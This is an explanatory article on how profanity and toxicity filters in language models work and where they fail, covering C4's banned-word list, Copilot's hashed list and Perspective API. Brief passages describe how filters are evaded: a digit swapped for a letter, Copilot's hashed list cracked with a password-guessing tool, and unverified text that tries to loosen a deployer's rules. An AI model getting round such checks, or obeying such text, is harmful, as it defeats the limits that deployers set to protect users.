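# Profanity and toxicity filters in language models: how the defaults work and how they are bypassed

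## What counts as profanity and toxicity, and where a filter can act

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok around these models. The models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people often swear at and abuse one another. Most chatbots still stay polite unless someone asks for something else, because companies use profanity and toxicity filters. The word "filter" covers separate programs that check text, but people also use it for a model's learned tendency to be polite, which can't be switched off the way a separate program can.

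### Swearing, insult and hate

Profanity means swear words and crude expressions, whether or not the speaker aims them at anyone. "That's bloody brilliant," for example, is profane but friendly. According to *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022), there is no clear definition of a profanity, especially for words that also have a neutral meaning, such as "ass," which can mean a donkey.

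Toxicity is usually defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that will probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the web page of Perspective API, a service that scores comments. An insult or demeaning claim that contains no openly offensive word, such as "I'm sure you did your best; perhaps someone with more ability could take over", is called implicit toxicity. Sometimes the offence depends entirely on what accompanies the sentence. Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's technology chief in 2020, pointed out that "You smell great today" means something different beside a picture of a skunk than beside a picture of a flower.

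Hate speech depends on the target. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another aspect of their identity. According to the same page, international human rights law has no universal definition. "Shut up, nobody asked you" is toxic but isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target the person's identity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, separates personal attacks from hate speech on the same basis. Conversely, "People from that valley are charming, but never lend one of them money" disparages a group in mild words, and it wouldn't necessarily make anyone leave the conversation if all the listeners agreed with it.

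A list of swear words could miss a lot of hateful text. *Latent Hatred* (2021), which introduced a collection of 22,584 tweets from hate groups, reports expletives in only 3.2% of the hateful ones. Its compilers were looking for sarcasm, metaphor and indirect phrasing, so the figure can't be generalized to the web at large. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) distinguishes offensive language, which depends on wording and the reader's reaction, from abuse, which depends on the writer's intention. It notes that a word list alone can compete with other methods at detecting offensive language.

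Malmasi and Zampieri (2018), in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, tested whether a program could tell the two apart. Their best system correctly classified 80% of 14,509 tweets that human annotators had sorted into hate speech, offensive language without hate, and neither. Calling every tweet inoffensive would have scored 50%. The system used older methods that relied on short sequences of words and letters. They also reported that the annotators disagreed with one another, a problem that is harder to solve with better engineering. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people who have suffered harassment are more likely to rate comments as toxic, and that tuning a classifier to the individual reader improved its accuracy by 86% on average. A single standard will therefore be wrong for many people, however well a program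 applies it.

### How a model comes to swear

A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns each score s into a probability by dividing e^s by the sum of e^s over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "What a load of" and only three tokens are available: "crap" with a score of 2, "rubbish" with 1 and "nonsense" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Decoding selects one token using these probabilities, often by a weighted random draw. The selected token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

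The scores come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the training text more probable. This procedure does not favour polite text, so if insults tend to follow insults in the training text, a hostile message makes a hostile continuation more likely. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the web corpus as the source of the problem.

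In 2020, when companies trained chatbots less heavily to be polite than they do now, the MIT Technology Review article *How to make a chatbot that isn't racist or sexist* quoted a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Asked about the problems of Ethiopia, the chatbot answered that the country's existence "cannot be justified". That answer is toxic on any ordinary reading, but it contains no swear words and may not be hate speech either, because the United Nations' definition leaves out remarks about states.

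### Six places to stop a reply

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The bank is the deployer, the company that builds a product on a model and sets its instructions and filters. A customer whose card has failed for the third time types "what the hell is wrong with you people". A model trained only on web text might well reply just as rudely, and someone can prevent that in six places.

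| Place | When it takes effect | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before training | The model's developer |
| Training | Before release | The developer, and anyone who retrains a model whose files are public |
| System prompt | Before the customer's first message | The deployer |
| Decoding | At every token | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer or a cloud provider |
| Check on the finished text | Before the customer sees the reply | The deployer, often with a filter from the developer or cloud provider |
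| Product settings | Around the whole exchange | The deployer, and the user where the product offers a switch |

**Training data.** The developer can remove passages that contain a word from a list, or passages that score high for toxicity on a classifier, a program that assigns text a category or a score. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making models less toxic, describes both methods and calls word lists brittle. When Emily Dinan and her colleagues at Facebook worked on the chatbot BlenderBot in 2020, they tried cutting whole topics, such as politics and religion, from its training data. MIT Technology Review observed that this removes much good text along with the bad. A model can also still repeat an offensive word that the user types, even if the word never appeared in its training data.

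Shao and colleagues rewrote toxic passages instead of deleting them. They then trained GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, further on the rewritten text and had it continue each test passage 25 times. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. This drop may be slightly overstated, because the classifier that graded the continuations, Detoxify, had also helped select the rewritten passages. The model had also already learned from web text before the experiment, so it did not start from clean data.

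**Training.** After a model has learned to continue text, the developer can train it on pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. For the bank's customer, one answer might be an apology and the other a rude retort. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of this training, raises the probability of the apology relative to the retort, and penalises drifting too far from the original model to preserve its other abilities. Dinan's team favoured an earlier version of this idea, training BlenderBot to change the subject. When a user called old people gross, the ordinary version agreed, while the safer version suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

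**System prompt.** The deployer gives the model these standing instructions before the user's first message. The bank might write that the assistant must remain courteous and never swear, even at a customer who does. A system prompt takes little effort to write, but how well it works depends on the model's training. *UniDetox* (2025) compared detoxification methods and found that a safety instruction placed before the text had no positive effect on GPT-2 XL and only a limited one on OPT-6.7B, another older model. Both models had learned to continue text, but they lacked the training in following instructions that modern chatbots receive.

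**Decoding.** Whoever runs the model can change the scores before a token is drawn. In the example above, subtracting 3 points from the score for "crap" lowers its probability from 67% to 9% and raises that of "rubbish" to 67%. Deciding which tokens to lower, and by how much, is hard because the same penalty in every sentence would also spoil harmless ones. Shao and colleagues rewrite text using a small model they trained on hate speech, and lower the scores of tokens to which it gives a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. Polite insults are difficult for any such method because each word is harmless on its own.

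**A filter can check the finished text.** A classifier or a guard model (a language model used to judge whether text breaks a policy) can examine the complete reply, and the product can then withhold it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives its judges a written toxicity policy that includes coded language and "seemingly neutral statements" that marginalise a group, and exempts academic discussion and direct quotation for analysis. Applying such a policy takes context, which simpler classifiers often lack. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares seven classifiers that receive each comment without the one it answers, so "Yes, all of them" would look harmless to them whatever the question had been. An outside check also needs extra computing power, and it doesn't change the model, which is just as offensive if someone removes the check.

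**Product settings.** *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the things besides the model that shape what users experience. A setting often works through one of the other places where a filter can act. For example, a switch for adult language may change the system prompt or relax the check on the output. An app for writing comedy might offer such a switch, but the bank presumably would not.

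### Override and evasion

A default is what a model or service does when nobody has asked for anything else. An override is a change to that default that the provider permits, and evasion is getting output past a filter meant to stop it. People report both as "bypassing the filter", which makes some filters look much weaker than they are.

OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor deployers can change, from defaults, which they can. In OpenAI's own example, a user's request to be roasted should generally override the lower-ranking policy against abusive language. Some defaults change only in response to an explicit instruction, while others can change because of context alone. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a request for a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing, so a user who gets a swearing pirate this way has not bypassed anything.

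In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic arranges the permissions in layers. Deployers, whom Anthropic calls operators, can adjust the model's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the deployer's limits. Anthropic wants the model to be more cautious about loosening a default than about tightening one. Suppose the system prompt permits cursing, but the user's message contains text, supposedly from the deployer, that forbids it. The model can comply without checking where the text came from, because it would honour the same request from a user. The model should be more suspicious of unverified text that permits cursing.

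The wording of a request is not enough to classify it. "Swear as much as you like" is an ordinary override in a general chatbot whose provider allows it. The same words are an attempt at evasion in a bank's assistant whose system prompt forbids swearing to customers, even if the model's developer has no objection to swearing as such. If the assistant swears at a customer who only asked about a card, the default has failed without any override or evasion. Anthropic generally holds unrequested output to a higher standard than requested output.

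### What a filter gets wrong

A filter that relies on a classifier needs a threshold, the score above which it acts. The classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* usually have thresholds of 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. *IF-GUIDE* uses a lower threshold of 0.25 to clean training data, where removing a harmless passage doesn't inconvenience a customer. The score normally expresses how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how severe it is. For example, Google Cloud's *Moderate text* says that "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes a worse injury.

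A false positive is harmless text that a filter flags, and a false negative is toxic text that it misses. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. If 0.5% of 1,000,000 replies are toxic, a filter that catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest makes 4,500 correct flags and 9,950 false ones, so its precision is about 31%.

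| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless replies | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 4,500 out of 14,450, or about 31%, so more than two in three blocked replies are harmless. Toxic replies are so rare that the 1% of harmless replies wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of toxic replies caught. If 5% of the replies were toxic, the same filter would have a precision of about 83%. A higher threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall. If it cut wrong flags to 0.1% of harmless replies and recall to 60%, precision would rise to about 75%, but 2,000 toxic replies would get through instead of 500.

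Published error rates need careful reading for the same reason. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a check of a language model's verdicts on conversations among programmers. Of 4,800 conversations that the model had passed, 4 were toxic, and of 200 that it had called toxic, 7 were not. The paper gives these as a false-negative rate of 0.083% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. But these are shares of the conversations the model passed and called toxic, while the usual rates are shares of the texts that are actually toxic and actually harmless. The paper's method would give the filter in the table a false-negative rate of 0.05% instead of 10%, and a false-positive rate of 69% instead of 1%. The GitHub sample also excluded conversations that a second automated check had flagged for review, presumably the harder ones.

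False positives affect some speakers more than others. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two classifiers on examples of queer slang that all its annotators had judged harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, one flagged 7.81% of the examples and the other 31.16%. The classifier that flagged 7.81% is part of the pipeline that cleans Dolma, a dataset for training language models, so its mistakes remove harmless speech from the training data.

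It is sometimes unclear whether a classifier has made a mistake. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) discusses a request for an absurd, profanity-filled paragraph on why one should not drink and smoke before skydiving. The request is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, the dataset it comes from, but classifiers trained on a different dataset flagged it as harmful. The researchers thought that verdict reasonable too, though it counted as an error in their scores.

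## Banned-word lists in the C4 training corpus and GitHub Copilot

The simplest profanity filter is a program that searches text for words on a banned list. It needs no training and takes very little compute, and anyone who can read the list can work out why the filter acted. Google used such a list to clean C4, a collection of text for training models, and GitHub built one into its programming assistant, Copilot.

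### How list matching works

Suppose a list has three entries, "ass", "damn" and "hell", and the text is "Hello, class. Damn the PASSPORT office!" A typical program goes through four steps:

1. It splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks. Here it gets six.
2. It normalises the words so that trivial variants look alike. "PASSPORT" becomes "passport" and "Damn" becomes "damn".
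3. It compares each word with the list.
4. If it finds a match, it deletes the text, masks the word with asterisks or blocks the message.

If the program compares whole words, it finds only "damn". If it uses substring matching, which looks for the entries anywhere inside a word, it also finds "hell" in "hello" and "ass" in "class" and "passport", so four of the six words count as profane. Such false matches are known as the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. A program that replaces "ass" with "butt" wherever it occurs will also turn "classic" into "clbuttic".

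People still use substring matching because whole-word matching misses "damned" and "goddamn" unless the list includes every form. Normalisation has a similar weakness, since it only undoes the changes its programmer thought of. When Microsoft banned a rude nickname for itself on a chat server, users at first got past the ban by swapping a letter for a digit, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word Microslop in its Copilot Discord server*.

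Splitting text into words is also harder in some languages. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a program needs another way to find word boundaries before it can compare whole words. *GlotCC* (2024), which introduced a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, reports a lack of tools for filtering out adult content and other unwanted text, and says this is a considerable problem for some languages, including those without explicit word boundaries.

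Even perfect splitting doesn't help with a word that has two meanings. *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, prints the list of words that the model's developer used to exclude documents from the training data. It includes "zak", which is both an insult and the ordinary word for a bag, and "pleuritis", an inflammation of the lining of the lungs, because Dutch speakers often swear with the names of diseases. The filter would remove a medical page about pleuritis. The developer acknowledges that some entries are ambiguous but defends the broad list, arguing that the model had already been through its main training and needed only high-quality text on top. The developer plans to add other measures, such as automatic classification, in later versions.

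### One word removes a whole page

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made to train a model called T5. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed whatever seemed unlikely to be useful. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they removed any page that contained a word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". They removed only the line, not the whole page, when they found the word "Javascript", because it often appeared in warnings to enable it.

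Removing every page that contains a listed word removes long pages more often than short ones. If a proportion *p* of words is on the list, the chance that a page of *n* words contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose that one word in 10,000 of respectable prose is listed. The rule would then remove about 5% of 500-word pages, 39% of 5,000-word pages, and over 99% of 50,000-word books. These figures are only illustrative, because real swear words tend to cluster.

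In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the banned-word list. The corpus has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed.

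According to Dodge and colleagues, the compilers of C4's banned-word list originally wanted to keep bad words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A wrong match there hides one suggestion, which the user can still type, but in C4 it removes a whole document from the training data, so the list needed to be much more precise.

### Whose pages the list removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still be harmful, since a page about politics can be abusive, but the sample suggests that the list removed a great deal besides pornography.

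They then measured how strongly each of 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, divides the share of pages with a given term that the list removes by the share of all pages that it removes, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. If the list removed 8% of all pages but 16% of those that mention a certain group, the ratio would be 2. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values.

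One likely reason is that the list contains the word "sex". A program that splits text at hyphens will find it in "same-sex marriage", and several of the removed pages were about same-sex relationships. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of marriage law.

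Removal rates differed most by dialect. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of pages classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, 7.2% of those classified as "other", and 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

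These rates may be misleading because the program judges dialect from vocabulary, and the banned list includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly form of address. The same word could therefore make the program label a page as African American English and make the list remove it. The program was also trained on tweets, so it may misjudge longer web pages. African American English makes up 0.07% of documents in C4, and its share would have been about 0.11% if the list had removed no pages. The list made the dialect rarer, but the web archive or the other filters account for most of its rarity.

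Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from web pages. They argue that models trained on data filtered this way will work worse on text by and about minorities, for instance in translation and search. This is plausible, but they audited the data and did not train new models to test it.

### GitHub Copilot's hashed list

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a coded list of banned words. NYU's *Banned*, a short account of his findings, puts the number at 1,170. Copilot would not respond to input that contained a listed word or show a suggestion that contained one.

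GitHub had stored the words as hashes. A hash is a number computed from a piece of text, and the same text always gives the same number. A very crude hash would add up the letters' positions in the alphabet, so "hell" becomes 8 + 5 + 12 + 12 = 37. To check a new word, the program computes its hash and looks for that number on the list, so the word "hell" doesn't need to be stored anywhere. This crude hash can't distinguish "hell" from "main", a very common name in programming that also comes to 37. Real hash functions scramble the letters much more thoroughly, so such coincidences are rare.

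NYU doesn't give GitHub's reason for hashing the list. Companies usually hash such lists to avoid shipping a readable collection of slurs and to make the lists harder for users to get round. The hash of "class" isn't usefully related to the hash of "ass", so a program that hashes whole words can't make the Scunthorpe mistake of blocking one because it contains the other. It also can't recognise "damned" if only "damn" is listed.

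Hashing doesn't hide a word from someone who can guess it. Nobody can simply reverse a good hash, but anyone who knows the method can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list, and a computer can make a huge number of guesses. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published a tool that does this with a password-guessing program. Swear words are short and well known, so they are about as easy to guess as bad passwords.

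The recovered list also included words that are not profane or toxic in themselves: "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to prevent embarrassment rather than to protect users. In his view, no company wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry". This makes some sense for GitHub, since programmers rarely need a suggestion about socialism and a bad one might make the news. But a word list blocks these terms in a program that processes election results or a table of countries just as it does in a political rant.

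Ordinary programming terms caused more trouble. In an online discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions when their code contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where software has to sort clothes and customers by age and gender. Another objected that Copilot shut down on most of the files in such a project. As with C4, a single word affected everything around it. The complaints don't prove that the 2021 list was responsible, because users could see only that the suggestions had stopped.

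The user who opened the discussion about Copilot's filter reported it as a bug, objecting that the behaviour was unexpected and undocumented. When a filter silently withholds a suggestion, a programmer may spend an hour looking for a fault in the editor, whereas replacing a word with asterisks at least shows people that there is a filter.

### What happens to a model when toxic text goes

One could evaluate Copilot's list by looking at individual suggestions. Evaluating C4's list requires training models with and without it, because the list was supposed to produce a better model.

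For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models on different versions of the data, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For some models, they removed documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. For others, they removed the *least* toxic documents or applied C4's word list. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text, and how well it could recognise toxic text after further training on that task. The table gives the results for C4 as average changes from a model trained on the unfiltered text.

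| What they removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic writing | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents scoring above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Documents scoring above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Documents with a word on the list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

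Filtering with the word list made the model write about a quarter less toxic text, but it removed more text than necessary. The classifier, at a threshold of 0.7, achieved nearly the same reduction while removing 14% of the text instead of 21%. On the Pile, a second collection that includes many books, the list removed 29% of the text for a reduction of 28%, while the classifier removed 19% for a reduction of 27%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective API to decide whether the models' writing was toxic.

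Filtering also lowered the model's average score on general questions about subjects such as science and medicine, by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3. Longpre and colleagues note that the score may have fallen simply because the model had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because removing the least toxic 8% of the text raised the average by 1.7%.

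Books may partly explain this. In the Pile, they contain far more profanity and sexual content than the average document, but they also score higher for quality on a program that rates text by its resemblance to Wikipedia articles and published books. A filter against swearing therefore removes some of the best-written text. Conversely, when the researchers removed the lowest-quality 9% of C4, the model answered questions better but wrote 7.3% more toxic text. Choosing documents is therefore not enough to make a model both knowledgeable and polite.

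### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of these models were raw text predictors. A modern chatbot goes through further training before anyone uses it, after which a cleaner starting point may no longer matter. A cleaner start may even make the later training harder, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

Li and colleagues start from the idea, common among researchers, that a model represents a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as the largest value of |*v_i* · *v_j*| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and illness have a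 dot product of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.8 units away from illness, which might make it worse at discussing medicine.

In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. They inferred that a model trained on very little toxic text will represent toxicity in a way that is entangled with other concepts, so nobody can suppress it without affecting those concepts too.

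They tested this by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Every version learned from the same amount of C4 text, plus enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to make each version less toxic in four ways: an instruction to be respectful, steering (shifting the model's internal numbers away from the toxicity direction as it writes), ordinary training on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, the training on pairs of answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of texts for a model to continue. The ToxiGen texts concern 13 demographic groups, and the RealToxicityPrompts texts are unfinished passages meant to provoke toxic continuations.

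| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan text | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

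Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the model trained without it. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, and shrank at higher proportions.

The impressive figures for strong steering are partly misleading, because strong steering damaged the model. In the model with 10% 4chan text, it cut the probability given to the correct next word of ordinary web text by almost half on average, compared with about a quarter in the model without 4chan text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other, which did about as much damage. At those settings, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

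The results for direct preference optimisation are more persuasive because the method is common in practice, it harmed the two models about equally, and the 4chan text still lowered the score on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0. However, the researchers added the 4chan text without removing other text, so the models that received it were trained on more text in total, and the extra training might have helped by itself. The models were also tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion of 4chan text by experiment.

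If the result carries over to large models, the value of a word list depends on whether the model will be trained further. A company that is certain to do that training might do better to leave some abusive text in the data. The same text is harmful when a developer releases the raw model, because users then get the results in the top row of the table.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Shao and colleagues rewrite toxic passages to try to keep the information in them without teaching models to insult people. As the rewriting model generates text, the program penalises tokens that their small hate-speech model favours. At each step, it measures the difference *δ* between the two models' probabilities and computes *α* = ln(1 + *δ*) / (1 + ln(1 + *δ*)), which is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. This number determines both how many tokens the program penalises and how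 heavily, so harmless sentences stay mostly as they were.

The program writes several versions of each passage and picks the one with the best combined score for harmlessness (1 minus toxicity) and similarity to the original. With equal weights, a version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.7 scores (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. The program would choose it over a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.75.

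GPT2-XL's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.54 to 0.18 after training on the rewritten text. This is a larger improvement than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract starts from 0.42, the score of the best rival methods. Most of the improvement came from adjusting token scores. When Shao and colleagues only asked the rewriting model to remove the toxicity, the figure was still 0.48. They also left insults about disability out of the rewritten text to test whether the improvement would extend to them, and the chance for those insults fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

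However, the retrained models wrote worse. GPT2-XL's continuations contained about half as many different word pairs for their length as before. For LLaMA2-7B, a larger model from 2023, perplexity (a standard measure of how unnatural text is, as scored by another model) rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 40.9% to 38.6%. GPT2-XL lost only one point on the same exam, but its original score of 31.8% was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

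Shao and colleagues suggest that developers could also use rewritten text for a model's initial training, but they did not test this. They also did not compare rewriting with deleting the same passages, which would be the natural test for a corpus like C4. Rewriting would also take far more computation, because it means running a language model several times over the whole passage, while checking a page against a list takes a tiny fraction of a second.

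Rewriting might not solve the problem of dialect either. Shao and colleagues report that their method removes non-standard spellings along with toxic vocabulary and can weaken sarcasm, tone and emotional force. A page in African American English might stay in the corpus but be rewritten in standard English.

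## Scoring text for toxicity with Perspective API

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API both to choose their training text and to grade the models they trained on it. Perspective API is a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites deal with abusive comments. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and report that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026.

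### From raters' votes to a score

Perspective was trained on real comments rated by people. According to Google's account, reproduced on the website of the moderation tool ModsysML, the comments came from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and between 3 and 10 crowdsourced raters marked whether each one contained a given attribute. The attributes include toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language.

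A comment's training label for an attribute is the share of raters who said it had that attribute. If 6 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, its toxicity label is 0.6, and training moves the model's score for that comment closer to 0.6. The model can then score comments that nobody has rated. It scores each attribute separately, so "That's bloody brilliant" could score high for profanity and low for insult.

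The score is therefore meant to estimate how many readers would object to a comment, not how strongly. Google's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. The insult is mild, but most people recognise it as one. "Lovely house. I'd check the smoke alarm" could be a threat of arson, but if only three readers in ten took it that way, it should score about 0.3. Jigsaw had to ask annotators a different question when it wanted to rank comments by severity for a public competition. It says they saw two comments and identified the more toxic one.

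Hartmann and colleagues dispute even the "8 out of 10" reading, because Jigsaw adjusts the scores to a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section. If a score *s* were exactly the probability that a comment is toxic under that even split, then in a forum where a proportion *p* of comments is toxic, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic would be *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If 5% of the comments are toxic, a score of 0.8 gives odds of 4 × 1/19, or a probability of about 17%. A score of 0.95 gives 50%. Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but "8 out of 10" is at best an approximation.

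Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for raters required only one of the two. A long, polite account of a divorce could therefore count as toxic on a football forum if it was likely to make someone leave. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so toxicity doesn't always drive readers away.

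The attributes also overlap. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that people who agreed a comment was toxic disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Perspective scores each text alone, so it can't use the surrounding conversation to settle such questions. It also processes only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from the published documentation.

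### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, and its moderators would judge 1,020 of them abusive. The numbers below are invented, but they show the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Comments flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 620 | 180 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 980 | 1,020 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 350 more abusive comments and wrongly flags another 150. Lowering it to 0.3 catches 360 more, but wrongly flags another 840. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged comments. A moderator can read and release a harmless comment in a few seconds, but an automatic rejection may be final.

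ModsysML reproduces Google's advice that a site with few moderators might publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team might concentrate on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. Google also warns against fully automated moderation. But Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the manual for a comment-system add-on, describes software that by default rejects comments scoring above 0.8.

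Google suggests trying thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for studies of harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for removing toxic text from training data, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Researchers often use lower ones. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 that Longpre and colleagues tested on C4 were very low by Google's standard. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about abuse through technology, followed earlier work in counting Reddit comments that scored above 0.5 as toxic. It cautions that the scores are signals and can't establish what a writer intended.

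### From comment sections to language models

Perspective's developers designed it for human conversations. In Tech Brew's 2023 article *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. To evaluate a model, a developer gives it unfinished passages from RealToxicityPrompts and uses Perspective to score the continuations.

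Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector of toxicity or hate speech, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. One researcher classified the papers by type of use and checked the classifications against a language model's. They matched in about 80% of cases, so the exact split is less certain than the total.

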